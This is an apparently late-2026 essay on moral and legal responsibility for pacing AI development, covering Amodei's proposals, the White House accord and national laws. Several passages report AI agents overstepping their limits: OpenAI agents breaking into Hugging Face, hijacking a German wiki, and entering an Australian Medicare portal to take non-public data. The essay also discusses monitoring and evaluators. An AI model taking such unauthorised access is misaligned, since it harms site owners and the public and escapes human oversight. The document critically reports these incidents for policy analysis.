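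Jonas wanted people to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones when the effects of a technology are uncertain. He held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence to achieve a great good, although doing so might be permissible to avoid an even greater evil. On this view, the hope of curing diseases would not justify a serious risk of human extinction. The rule is less helpful when building a technology and not building it could both lead to disaster. For example, someone who thinks only advanced AI can stop a deadly engineered virus could cite Jonas in favour of building the AI.

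Iris Marion Young focused on harm that arises when many people follow normal rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. A shopper who buys clothes made in a factory with terrible conditions isn't to blame in the way the factory's owner is, but she has a reason to support reform. How much she should do depends on her power, how much she benefits from the current system, what she would gain from reform, and whether she belongs to a group that can act together.

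Young's account fits AI investors, chip suppliers and business customers well, since most of them do nothing unusual, yet together they keep the race going. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who repeatedly fail to carry out such a duty must at some point be to blame, because otherwise they could ignore it forever.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, placed responsibility on scientists and engineers in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (April 2000). He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct, and he called on researchers to give up the most dangerous work and adopt a code of conduct like doctors' Hippocratic oath. The legal scholar John McGinnis replied that such an oath would fail because governments might pressure scientists, money might tempt them, and they often can't tell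 which research will prove harmful.

McGinnis's reply shows that an oath is not enough, but researchers may still have a special duty because they often see a danger before anyone else does. A researcher who can't stop a project can report what she knows, and a company or government can protect her when she does.

### The duties of those who delay

Kurzweil answered Joy by asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the same technology. People who delay a beneficial technology are partly responsible for the harm it would have prevented in the meantime. A government that bans a medicine fails to help patients and also stops others from helping them.

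This doesn't make every delay wrong, but it obliges the people responsible to explain what danger they hope to reduce and what evidence would end the delay. They should hold back only the dangerous uses where possible, and fund the research needed to make the technology safe. A decades-long ban, like the American ban on strep A vaccine trials, needs regular review by people who would have to answer for the deaths it fails to prevent. If patients bear most of the harm from a delay that protects everyone else, it is fair for everyone else to help pay for other treatments.

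The case for more delay can also change over time. In the earlier example, waiting six months for a more careful developer leads to 12,000 deaths but prevents 30,000 expected deaths. If another six months would lower the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point more, it would prevent 5,000 expected deaths but lead to another 12,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, though, the same half a percentage point would prevent about 40 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the benefit would be greater still for anyone who, like Jonas, counts future generations.

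## Who decides about AI today, and who answers for it

Very few people could order a delay in AI development. The chief executives of a handful of companies can stop a training run, and a few governments could stop many at once. Everyone else affects the pace mainly by making it easier or harder for those people to continue.

### What each group can stop

Company leaders have the most direct control over AI. In 2026 they paused training, held back a finished model and restarted work on dates they chose themselves. Their boards can overrule or dismiss them. Directors normally owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people its work affects. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.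 Someone whose computers were damaged by an Anthropic agent could sue the company, but could not sue its directors for putting growth first.

Researchers can refuse work, resign or warn the public. A single resignation rarely stops a project, but it can draw attention. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic helped bring safety fears into the mainstream. Employees seldom have to answer in court for what a model does. Those who speak out risk their jobs, although a California law now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

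Investors and chip suppliers could withhold the money and chips that AI companies need. In 2026 investors mostly kept funding them. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion, while the leaders of both companies were backing slower progress. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. Export rules limit where Nvidia can sell its best chips, but the company generally isn't responsible for what its customers train on them.

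Governments can do more than any company because they can bind all developers under their authority at once. In June President Trump instead ordered a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). When a government declines to regulate, voters rather than courts usually hold it accountable.

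The public can vote, sue and stop buying AI products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports an August survey of Australians in which 44 per cent saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, and most of the rest were conflicted. These answers are evidence of worry, but they don't show whom people would trust to make decisions about AI. Australians also can't vote in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

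### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country could slow down alone.

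OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes its statement that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman had already begun to change his tone after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" itself against new capabilities.

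By September, Dario Amodei thought that time had come. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI was starting to help build its successors, and that a stronger system behaving like the agents at Hugging Face could do far more damage. He warned that within six to twelve months such agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

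His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside inspectors the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
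- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was in effect defending each company's right to decide for itself when to slow down. That works when a danger mainly threatens the developer, but not when one company's mistakes can harm a more careful one.

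Trump refused to slow AI. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times also attacked the essay, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. That condition makes his third step harder to achieve, because a government has little reason to accept limits designed to keep it in second place.

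### Self-interest and the cost of delay

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, since regulation can change which uses of AI make money.

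A general slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. Still, embedded evaluators might find embarrassing faults at Anthropic, and a warning that the industry is losing control of its products might not attract investors. We can't tell from Amodei's motives whether he is right about the danger, but they are a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

He has since moved some way towards that view. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the size of the risks depends on choices made by developers and by the societies that govern them. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposes five elements for any effective AI law, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit. He also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. thezvi remains unconvinced because Anthropic is itself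 racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and because he considers its safety standards still "woefully inadequate".

Others, including Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, think more people would die if AI were delayed, because cures would come later. Amodei takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

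If he is right, delaying those cures by a year would lead to a great many deaths. But slowing the development of new models doesn't necessarily delay cures by the same amount. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for medicines, and patients would have to wait for clinical trials either way. The number of deaths a slowdown would cause depends on how many cures need a model that doesn't exist yet, which nobody knows.

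### Duties that bind and duties that don't

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

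At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says each company is to have its internal team and auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

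The table compares the accord with the main legal duties and with the talks between the United States and China.

| Arrangement | Who must do what | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies carry out the controls and audits they promised | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
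| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
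| US–China dialogue | The two governments talk about AI and share a channel for incidents | None |

A company could openly withdraw from the accord without breaking any law, but it might face a lawsuit for misleading investors if it ignored the accord while telling them it was complying.

The EU has the strongest powers in the table, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), reports are due within 15 days for serious incidents and within two days for the most severe. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The public therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

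Fortune also reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like this one. California's law does require some reports, but its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an agent can break into a website without the company having to report it. The state's fines are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that spending. An order to stop using a model would matter far more to the company than a fine.

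The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue doesn't limit what either country may build, but it gives the two governments a place to discuss limits.

### The Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and took some data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

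| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
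| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions in parliament's AI inquiry | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before it told anyone in Australia. It then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, although Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week earlier. The agency's staff didn't see the email for a day and a half, and when they confirmed the weakness, they rated the impact as low.

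Altman declined to appear at the October hearing. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised and said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. A separate Senate inquiry asked Altman and Amodei to appear, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

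No court or regulator has punished OpenAI. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no existing law, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it is unclear whether the agent did. So far, OpenAI has mainly faced embarrassment and the expense of its own review, which has led it to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide.

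Australia plans a regulator that could penalise developers for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that a company would commit a crime if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

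The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and until then AI companies can decide for themselves whether to report a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which is softer wording than some headlines suggest. The government hasn't published the review's findings, so Australians can't see whether the review traced the delay to particular people's decisions.

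### Bringing the decision closer to those it affects

Australians had no say in whether OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards. They learned about the agent 97 days after it entered one of their government's websites. If such an agent had caused serious damage, people outside the company would have suffered most of the harm, while its owners would have kept the profits from successful research.

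Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap by giving outsiders information earlier. At OpenAI, they might have shortened the 29 days between the record of the breach and the email. They could have shortened the 54 days before that record only if they had been watching the agents directly. Their independence would depend on who paid them and whether they could publish what they found. When METR inspected Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A regulator that chose the evaluators and received their full reports would reduce both problems.

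Governments could also require developers to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. This would give governments some warning of an intelligence explosion before the results reached customers. The reports would be more useful if rival states could trust each other's. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

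A more direct proposal is to limit how dangerous development may become. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, for example 1 per cent existential risk per month, which independent assessors would enforce. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent. If five companies each did so independently, the combined risk would be about 45 per cent. The AI Futures Project concedes that this system would need more preparation than simpler limits and might be hard to run well. Experts also disagree so widely about existential risk that the choice of assessors could matter more than the limit itself.

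Liability would leave the decision with the company but make it pay for more of the harm. This works best when victims can identify the company and it can afford to compensate them. The damage Amodei fears, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could bankrupt many developers, and no court could compensate anyone after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would help with large but survivable disasters, because an insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover before the company trained the model.
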